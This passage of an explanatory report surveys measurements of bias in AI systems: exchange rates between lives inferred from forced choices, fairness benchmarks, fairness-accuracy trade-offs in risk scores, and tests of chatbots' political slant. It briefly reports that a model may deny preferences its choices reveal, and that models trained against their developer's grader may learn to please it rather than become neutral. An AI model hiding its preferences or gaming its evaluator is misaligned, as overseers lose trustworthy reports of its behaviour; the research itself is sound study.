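A different kind of test has produced far more dramatic numbers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out what a model values from the choices it makes. They repeatedly gave a model two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or some number from another, and required it to pick one. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. They then fitted a curve for each group:

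*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *N* is the number of people saved, *a* measures how much the model responds to larger numbers, and *b* is the utility of saving one person. The "exchange rate" between Americans and Japanese people is the number of American lives the model values as much as one Japanese life, which was about ten for GPT-4o. The model also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. *Utility Engineering* notes that the same model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

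The results suited the critics' case. In *AI: White Lives Don't Matter*, a pseudonymous article that Pirate Wires republished in October, Arctotherium (2025) asked whether readers wanted the American military "inadvertently prioritizing Pakistani over American lives" because its analysts had consulted GPT-4o. Arctotherium then ran the test on newer models, covering race, sex and immigration status. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives at an eighth of Black lives. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but white people at about a twentieth of the others. Introducing a follow-up by Arctotherium in November, Pirate Wires described Grok as the only truly egalitarian model.

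Ratios like these are less precise than they look, partly because of the curve used to calculate them. Setting the two utilities equal gives *N* = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*), where *a* and *b*₁ are the values for Americans and *b*₂ is the value for Japanese people. If *b*₂ is one unit higher than *b*₁, the rate is 2.7 Americans for one Japanese person when *a* is 1, and about ten when *a* is 0.43. A modest preference can therefore produce an enormous ratio if the model's utility rises only slowly with the number of people saved.

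Forcing the model to choose affects the results even more. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeats the comparison with GPT-4o for 11 countries, using a four-point scale with no neutral answer and a five-point scale that includes "No preference". The model favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" for every pair of countries on the five-point scale.

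The original wording also left out what would happen to the people in the option the model rejected. One reader reran the published code on GPT-4o after specifying that saving one group meant the other group died, and the rate fell from 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7. *Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the prompts deliberately asked the model to compare two pieces of news, and that giving models room to reason brought the rates much closer to one.

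A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model will behave neutrally, as the explanations in Karvonen and Marks's experiment show. The models Rozado tested also had almost no preference when they scored CVs one at a time, but a clear one when they had to choose. Employers do have to choose between finalists, but hardly anybody asks a chatbot to decide which nation's patients should live. The exchange rates are reasonable evidence that models lean consistently when asked one kind of question, but poor evidence that a model would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person or treat white users worse.

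### When treating everyone the same is a mistake

The hiring audits assume that a fair model gives the same answer for every group. That would be wrong for many questions, such as who has to register for the American military draft, because the law covers men but not women. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring such differences.

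Eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each test whether language models distinguish between groups when it is correct to do so. In half of the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question asks which group a synagogue could limit its search to when hiring an executive director who will plan its policies. The correct answer is Reform Jews, but a model that has learned only that employers may not consider religion will get it wrong.

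The researchers used two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference between groups that the model answers correctly, so a model that always answers "both the same" scores zero. Contextual awareness is the number of differences the model identifies correctly, divided by that number plus the number it wrongly claims between equal groups, so false claims of difference lower the score.

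Of the ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b did best on two established fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. On the new benchmarks, they seldom scored above 0.75. More capable models had better contextual awareness but were no better at recognising real differences.

Wang and colleagues then added common instructions against bias to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in almost every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. When instructed to pay more attention to group differences, models claimed differences that did not exist. The researchers didn't retrain any model, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of companies' fairness training.

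Critics can cite this as evidence that a demand for fairness makes models state falsehoods. Four of the benchmarks test factual knowledge of religion, occupations, law and asylum, and scores fell on all but the asylum benchmark. The finding is consistent with tests of DALL-E 3, in which a diversity instruction made historical pictures less accurate.

Defenders of fairness work can also cite the paper by Wang and colleagues, because it argues that models should often pay more attention to race and sex. Four of its eight benchmarks depend on facts and four on values. In one of the value-based benchmarks, a correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. Another counts a stereotypical assumption, such as that a Muslim is a terrorist, as more harmful than the same assumption about an atheist. Scores fell much further on the value-based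 benchmarks than on the factual ones, but a reader who opposes affirmative action would regard some of that fall as an improvement. Wang and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the values, and advise against averaging the eight results.

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) takes the defenders' argument further and contends that a model needs to consider identity to be competent. Its example is a model that helps assess a child's behaviour. A child's sex affects how the child expresses distress and how readily adults consider autism or ADHD, so a model that ignored sex could repeat mistakes that human experts have made. The paper also warns that careless use of the same knowledge leads to stereotyping.

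### What causes the preference

The preference could come from the text that models learn from, the ratings people give to their answers, or training meant specifically to reduce discrimination. *Utility Engineering* suggests the first. The values it measured became more alike as models grew more capable, even across companies, probably because the companies train on much of the same text. Arctotherium found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave almost the same results as GPT-5, and doubted that most developers had intended them. But DeepSeek might have trained its model partly on text written by American chatbots. If so, the model could have picked up a preference that those chatbots learned from ratings or anti-discrimination training.

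Rozado found that stereotypes had some influence. The more women there were in a profession in the United States, the more often models picked the woman, with a moderate correlation of 0.48. That could explain why the preference for women was stronger in some professions than in others, but not why models also picked women more often than men in professions where most workers are men.

Post-training is a plausible cause of the preference because the preference runs against the historical pattern of discrimination. If the training examples nearly always show a woman or a Black person as the victim of an unfair decision, a model may learn to favour women and Black people instead of disregarding sex and race. The evidence for this is thin. Dunivin and colleagues point to prominent evaluations in which training on human ratings made models less toxic but left their scores on identity-bias benchmarks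 unchanged. However, those benchmarks mostly test for harmful stereotypes, so a model's hiring decisions could shift without changing its scores.

Arctotherium believes that xAI, Musk's AI company, deliberately made Grok egalitarian, and has urged the company to publish its method. If xAI did, other developers could presumably do the same, but Grok's results alone do not show which part of the other companies' training produced the gap.

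The most direct test would give the same résumés to one model before post-training, after full post-training, and after post-training without the examples about discrimination. Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Rozado made this comparison, and Rozado leaves the cause open. Only a developer could easily produce the third version. Outside researchers can already compare the first two for many downloadable models, but a model without post-training follows instructions badly, so its hiring decisions would be harder to interpret.

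## Whether fairness corrections make predictions less accurate

Outsiders can rarely compare a chatbot with a version that had no fairness training. Such comparisons are much easier with simpler models that score people for loans, medical care, bail or jobs. A researcher can train a model on past cases, correct it for fairness, and compare both versions' predictions with what happened. Critics argue that the corrected version must be less accurate, and the legal claim that anti-discrimination duties force AI systems to give false outputs depends partly on this argument. The mathematics behind the argument is sound, but many real systems don't meet its assumptions.

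### The best rule and the best fair rule

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, gave the argument an exact form years before "woke AI" became a political label. Their example is a court that has to choose which defendants to detain before trial. Call the court's information about a defendant *X*, and let *r*(*X*) be the probability that a defendant with that record will commit a violent crime if the court releases them. A decision rule *d*(*X*) equals 1 for "detain" and 0 for "release". Detention has a cost, *c*, measured in violent crimes. If *c* is 0.25, it is just worth detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. The value of a rule is then:

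*u*(*d*) = E[*d*(*X*) × (*r*(*X*) − *c*)]

E means the average over all defendants. Each person the court detains contributes *r*(*X*) − *c*, which is positive only if that person's risk is above *c*. The best rule therefore detains exactly the people whose risk is above *c*, with the same cut-off for every race.

A fairness constraint changes the problem to this:

maximise *u*(*d*), subject to |*F*₁(*d*) − *F*₂(*d*)| ≤ *ε*

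*F*₁ and *F*₂ measure how the rule treats two groups, for example the share of each group that it detains, and *ε* is the largest gap allowed. The constraint only narrows the choice of rules, so the best remaining rule cannot be better than the best rule overall, and it is worse unless the best rule overall was already fair enough. To lose as little as possible, the court generally has to use a different cut-off for each group. It might detain white defendants whose risk is at least 10% but black defendants only if theirs is at least 20%.

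The conclusion depends on the court knowing the true risk for people in every group, predicting the outcome it wants to prevent, and having found the best unconstrained rule. It also depends on *u* including everything the court cares about. In this version, *u* gives every violent crime the same weight and every detention the same weight, and it leaves out long-term effects.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues then estimated how fairness constraints would affect violent crime, using the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected for its study of COMPAS. They trained their own risk model on 3,377 black and white defendants, without using race, and compared rules under which 30% of defendants would be detained. Detaining equal shares of both races raised estimated violent crime by released defendants by 9% compared with a rule that had no fairness constraint. Equal false-positive rates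 raised it by 7%, and a weaker condition, equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions, raised it by 4%. Under the first condition, 17% of the people detained were low-risk defendants who would have been released under the unconstrained rule. But under the unconstrained rule, 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones were detained.

### Why no score can satisfy every definition of fairness

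A separate piece of mathematics explains why the two sides in the COMPAS dispute could not both get the kind of fairness they wanted. It doesn't say that fairness reduces accuracy, but it does limit what anyone can demand of a score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

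Suppose a lender's model flags applicants it predicts will default. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that would default. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged applicants who would default. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters the model misses. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 applicants have different base rates, and the model has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both.

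| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers | 500 | 800 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The identity gives the same answers: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. But borrowers who would repay are four times as likely to be wrongly refused a loan in group A as in group B.

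The lender can equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up something else. It could lower group A's rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 0.8, but it could then flag only 125 people in group A and would miss 80% of the group's defaulters. Or it could raise group B's rate to 20% by flagging another 120 reliable borrowers. Half of the flags in group B would then be wrong, and nobody in group A would be better off.

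Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their first condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 30% must have the outcome in each group. The second is that both groups must have the same average score among people who go on to have the outcome, and the third is that they must have the same average score among people who do not.

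A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including a human judge's estimates. Defenders of fairness work therefore cannot reasonably require a score to be fair in every sense. Nor is an uncorrected score neutral between the definitions, as a critic might claim.

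### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Neither theorem implies that the model an organisation uses is the best one available. When it isn't, the reason is often that the label, meaning the outcome recorded in the training data, differs from the outcome that matters.

The best-known case is commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was at or above the 97th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood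 tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

The software did not use race. The bias came from its label, the next year's medical costs, which it used as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and to relations between Black patients and the health system, including mistrust and doctors' bias. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked it only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

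Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Measured by cost, the chronic-conditions model was less accurate, as its highest-risk patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Whether that counts as a loss depends on the care programme's purpose. Predicting cost was reasonable because one aim was to save money, but these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises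 in people with complex illnesses.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

This case doesn't refute the theorem, because the researchers corrected the target, as any competent engineer would want to do, and didn't impose a fairness constraint. But measuring overall accuracy had not revealed the mistake. The researchers found it by comparing patients of different races who had the same score, which is ordinary fairness work.

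Bail models learn from arrests, which creates a similar problem that is harder to fix. A model that predicts arrests well will overstate the risk of any group that police arrest more readily for the same conduct. The estimates by Corbett-Davies and colleagues also use violent-crime arrests to measure violent crime. A label that could be biased isn't necessarily biased, but bias is harder to check for here. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with blood tests, whereas researchers who study reoffending have no equally good independent measure.

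### Missing data and competing models

If most of a model's training cases come from one group, its risk estimates will usually be worse for other groups, even if it was trained on the right label. Better data about those groups can improve both accuracy and fairness, as may have happened with the face-analysis products in *Gender Shades*.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example of how missing information can hide discrimination. Suppose that 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend and that a court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. Its model uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores them for white defendants and gives every white defendant a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet the court detains some black defendants and no white ones. Using prior arrests for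 white defendants too would make the model more accurate and fairer.

The American property tax is a real case of prediction with incomplete information. County assessors estimate what each house would sell for, usually knowing less about it than a buyer would. Their estimates therefore tend towards the local average, which is too high for cheap houses and too low for expensive ones. As a result, owners of cheap houses pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, using records of 26 million sales. They counted an assessment system as fairer when it overtaxed cheap houses less.

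For each of 2,059 counties, the researchers built one model with three facts about each property and another with up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. In a second experiment, they added public census data about neighbourhoods to the counties' existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, improving together in 229 and moving in opposite directions in nine. The census data did not include race, but the new assessments were lower on average in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

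Property assessment is an easier case than bail because the study defines a perfectly accurate assessment as perfectly fair, and the researchers improved the models with more information, without forcing equality between groups. Greater accuracy can still make a system less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for owners of expensive homes that the county had overvalued. Smith and colleagues also warn that trade-offs between accuracy and fairness may be more common where assessors already use nearly the best possible methods.

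With the same data, developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) calls this model multiplicity. Suppose two hiring models each judge 80 of 100 applicants correctly. One spreads its 20 mistakes evenly between men and women, while the other makes most of them by rejecting qualified women. An employer using the second model could switch to the first without losing accuracy.

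American law has a related idea, the less discriminatory alternative. In a disparate-impact case, a firm can defend a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), the plaintiff can then respond with another practice that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact. If the practice is an algorithm, the alternative can be a different model.

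To find one, a developer trains many versions with different inputs or settings and measures each version's accuracy and group gap on cases it has not seen. The developer discards the versions that are too inaccurate and chooses the remaining one with the smallest gap. The developer should then test the chosen model on fresh data, because the best of hundreds of versions may have done well partly by chance. The final model can apply one rule and one cut-off to everybody, whereas the bail example used race-specific cut-offs.

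*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* concludes that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a model that discriminates less than the one it started with. This holds only if the first model is less accurate than the best possible one. Even then, the improvement may be small, and a firm may have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a larger one. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes this as an open question and mentions a rule that would require disparity to fall by two points for each point of accuracy lost.

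### What the trade-off costs in practice

The theorem shows that fairness corrections can lower accuracy, but not by how much. An early study of public programmes, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020), found almost no loss of accuracy using data from four settings. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental-health help to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The city of San Jose had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect for dangerous violations. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to identify 10,000 students likely to drop out. The fourth task was to identify 1,000 school projects likely to miss their fundraising targets.

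In each setting, the researchers measured recall, the share of people or projects in need that the programme would reach. Before correction, recall differed between groups by at least 50%, and by as much as 250% among the students. They then set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall on past data without changing the total number of places. When they tested the cut-offs on later data, the share of places that went to people or projects in need changed by less than one percentage point in every setting.

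The result was surprising at the time. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that it arises because a programme with few places takes only the people with the highest scores, and many people just below the cut-off are in real need too. The programme can therefore exchange some people just above the cut-off for others just below it with little loss of accuracy. They expected larger losses in programmes that reach further down the list, and where the data predict much less well for one group. They also found that every uncorrected model they tried in Kansas had a significant racial gap, so choosing the fairest of them would not have been enough. Their solution, separate cut-offs, could amount to disparate treatment if an employer or lender set them by race.

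A newer experiment with COMPAS data, reported in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), suggests that results depend heavily on the correction method. The uncorrected model was right 68.1% of the time, and its error rates differed between groups by 0.242 on the study's measure. The study's own method reduced that gap to 0.130 and accuracy to 67.8%, a drop in accuracy too small to distinguish from chance. Two older methods reduced accuracy to about 60% and still left gaps above 0.20.

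These losses look much smaller than the 7% rise in violent crime that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated for the same county. One reason may be that the new method left more than half of the gap in place, while the earlier study's method closed it completely. Closing the last part of a gap may reduce accuracy much more than closing the first part. The two studies also measured different things, and a change of a fraction of a point in overall accuracy can hide a larger change in the rare errors that matter most.

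Other recent results are less favourable. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a widely available tool on eight sets of predictions from areas such as lending, health and education. The tool leaves the trained model unchanged and chooses new cut-offs for each group. When it was set to equalise the shares of minority and majority law students predicted to pass the bar exam, it cut the gap by 96 to 97%. Accuracy fell by 14.8 and 15.9 percentage points in two of the three models, but by only one point in the third. In the health data, accuracy fell by 7.1 to 13.3 points.

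Some of this loss of accuracy has nothing to do with fairness. Narla's uncorrected models used ordinary cut-offs, while the corrected ones were tuned to predict both outcomes, such as passing and failing, equally well. Where one outcome is much more common, that change alone can lower overall accuracy considerably. Narla did not test an uncorrected model tuned this way, so the losses are best read as upper estimates.

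In the same experiments, the correction tool widened the gap in three of the four tests where it was initially below 0.05. For agricultural loans, one model's gap between types of business rose from 0.009 to 0.031. The tool reduced the gap in nine of the 14 tests where it was initially above 0.2, or in 13 of 14 after Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data.

### Corrections that leave every group worse off

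Most fairness measures are satisfied when two groups do equally badly. A developer can therefore meet them by making results worse for the better-off group without helping the other, as the lender in the earlier example would do by wrongly flagging another 120 reliable borrowers in group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. It argues that the standard methods tend to produce it because they are designed to achieve equality first and then preserve as much accuracy as possible.

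Narla's lending data contain an extreme case. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. After correction, the two rates were almost equal, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that relied on these predictions would refuse far more people at every income level, including the poor borrowers the correction was meant to help. The tool's different aim probably explains part of the rise.

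Levelling down has also occurred outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta built a system to show ads for opportunities such as housing to a more balanced audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested it with real ads. The system reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer of these ads. The settlement set no minimum for the total number shown.

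In simulations of ad delivery, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a fairness rule could harm some users without benefiting any group. Requiring the platform to also show the same total number of valuable ads as before can prevent this, but in the simulations women then gained and men lost.

Developers can also use a different definition of fairness. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares a rule that penalises any gap between groups with one that gives extra weight to the group that does worst. Penalising gaps can lower the better-off group's acceptance rate. Giving extra weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but the organisation may have to accept more people who go on to have bad outcomes.

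In medicine, some researchers doubt that training a model to be fair helps patients. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues of software that estimates heart-disease risk to decide who should take statins. The study found that including fairness in a model's training typically did not increase net benefit, which is the good done by correct treatment minus the harm of unnecessary treatment. Pfohl and colleagues recommended models that predict well for every group of patients. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024), Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues propose calculating net benefit separately for each group, which would reveal a correction that makes one group's care worse without improving another's.

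### When each side is right

The critics' case is strongest when the label records the outcome that matters, the data cover every group well, and the developer has already searched hard for a more accurate model. Predictions of loan default at a large bank nearly meet these conditions, although the bank has repayment data only on people it lent to. If two groups default at different rates and the bank must approve equal shares of both, it will have to refuse some people who would repay or accept more who would default. Defenders of the rule should acknowledge this loss of accuracy and argue that equal approval justifies it.

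Defenders are right about cases like the hospital software and the property tax, where the existing predictions were unfair because they were wrong about something important. In such cases, the uncorrected model is "more accurate" only because it better predicts a poor stand-in for the outcome that matters, or because nobody has tried a better model. They also have good evidence that correction can reduce accuracy only slightly when a programme has few places and many people who need them.

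An organisation can often find out which situation it is in by comparing the label with an independent measure in each group, looking for missing information where the errors are concentrated, and trying other models. If a large gap remains, closing it will probably make predictions less accurate. The organisation can measure the loss of accuracy by giving the corrected and uncorrected models the same aim and testing both on new cases. It should check the results for each group as well as the gap.

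Measuring accuracy cannot settle whether a fairness correction is worthwhile. Among Broward County defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime, the rule that best prevented violent crime detained 32% of those who were black and 14% of those who were white. Equalising those rates led to an estimated 7% more violent crime by the people released. A court could defend either choice, but it would have to weigh the liberty of people who would have harmed nobody against the safety of potential victims.

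## Whether chatbots lean left, and how neutrality is measured

Anyone measuring a chatbot's political slant first has to decide what counts as neutral, because they can't check its answer on the death penalty against an outcome, the way a bank can check a credit model's predictions against who repaid. By most of the standards researchers have tried, the default answers of most leading chatbots lean left in American terms, though usually not by much. xAI's Grok was the most left-leaning model in a 2025 survey but strongly favoured Republican candidates in a test a year later.

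### Political questionnaires

Researchers first tested chatbots with quizzes written for people and scored the replies in the same way. Users of the Political Compass, a popular quiz, rate how strongly they agree with a list of statements, and their answers place them on an economic scale and a social one. In early 2023 a team that included researchers at the Technical University of Munich concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", as Brookings reported. Other researchers used opinion polls. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares a model's answers to survey questions with the American public's.

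Both methods need a zero point. A quiz's designers choose its zero, and the other method uses average public opinion. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that researchers have not argued that either zero point is neutral. Some statements are also better tests of political views than others. Agreeing that poor children should have enough to eat is weak evidence of left-wing views, while agreeing that the state should own the banks is strong evidence. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, allow for this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how "difficult" each statement is to agree with.

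A more basic problem is that hardly anyone uses a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions, and its answers to them are unstable. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that small changes to a prompt can shift a model's apparent leaning. Adding an answer option can do the same. For example, GPT-4o stopped favouring some countries over others once it could choose "No preference".

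A test from October 2026 shows how much a chatbot's measured lean depends on forcing it to answer. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American midterm races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it was not simply backing likely winners.

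Those percentages leave out refusals. yam News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet that went through Convovo's data, counted 313 refusals by GPT and 375 by Grok among 1,437 answers each. With refusals included, GPT picked a Democrat in 75% of its answers, and Grok picked a Republican in 66%. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races. Few voters would have seen these picks, because Convovo used the interface for software developers, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the question.

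### Paired prompts

Hochman's 2023 comparison of a Trump story with a Clinton story was a small paired test. Anthropic built a large automated version, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One prompt might ask for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and its partner for an argument for the Republican one. A second model, the grader, reads both replies and judges whether they match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

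Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treated these four as about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic has since reported 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* (2026).

A model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request can pass this test and still lean left when a user asks an open question. A high score also does not mean that each reply is balanced. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model in the comparison, but it did so in only 46% of its replies, so a user who asked for one side would often get only that side.

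The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct Claude to be even-handed, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the result. Gemini scored highest even without one, but GPT-5's score might have been higher in the form that ChatGPT users see.

### OpenAI's test and the problem of self-grading

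OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question complains of "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 then grades each answer for five faults:

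- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means less bias. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones. The score measures how much bias the grader finds, whatever its direction, so it does not show whether GPT-5 leans left overall.

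OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many responses were about politics. Up to 1% of the political responses could have been biased if one in a hundred responses was about politics, and up to 10% if only one in a thousand was.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, called both companies' tests thoughtful but argued in *AI’s Political Architecture* that companies should not grade themselves. A model with a slant may not recognise that slant in an answer, and Hall's own research found that models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, on matters he describes as unrelated. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence for his concern. It found that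 models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

Anthropic had anticipated part of this criticism and regraded a sample of answers with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Claude also ranked two competitors above itself, which is evidence against crude favouritism. But two models that learned from much of the same text could agree and both be wrong. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one reply merely described the issue as complex.

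Another weakness of self-testing, which changing the grader cannot fix, is that developers also train their models on what they test. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for traits close to those its test measures, and OpenAI built its test partly to train its models. A model's score may therefore rise because the model has become more neutral, or only because it has learned to give answers that its developer's grader scores highly. Both companies also had a commercial reason to report good results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", and the July 2025 order had already made neutrality a condition of federal purchases.

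### Asking people of different parties

OpenAI's figures probably understate how much bias the public perceives, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Earlier in 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall measured that perception by putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and judged which party each answer favoured. The participants made 180,126 evaluations in total, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

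Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which respondents saw as roughly neutral. xAI's models had the second largest. One answer rated left-leaning, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, was an argument for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

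The agreement between parties matters because Republicans alone might have called any mainstream answer left-wing. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, and respondents of both parties rated unslanted answers as better. Still, the study measures perception, and users can see an answer as slanted because it is accurate, or see a bland refusal as neutral. The researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they had set out to assess how users see the models, not what the companies intend.

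### Neutrality as balanced approval

Stray and colleagues tried to solve the problem of the bland refusal with a stricter definition. Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) be how much people on one side of an issue approve of answer *y* to question *x*, from 0 to 1, and let *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the same for the other side. First discard every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

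choose *y* in *P*(*x*) to minimise |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|

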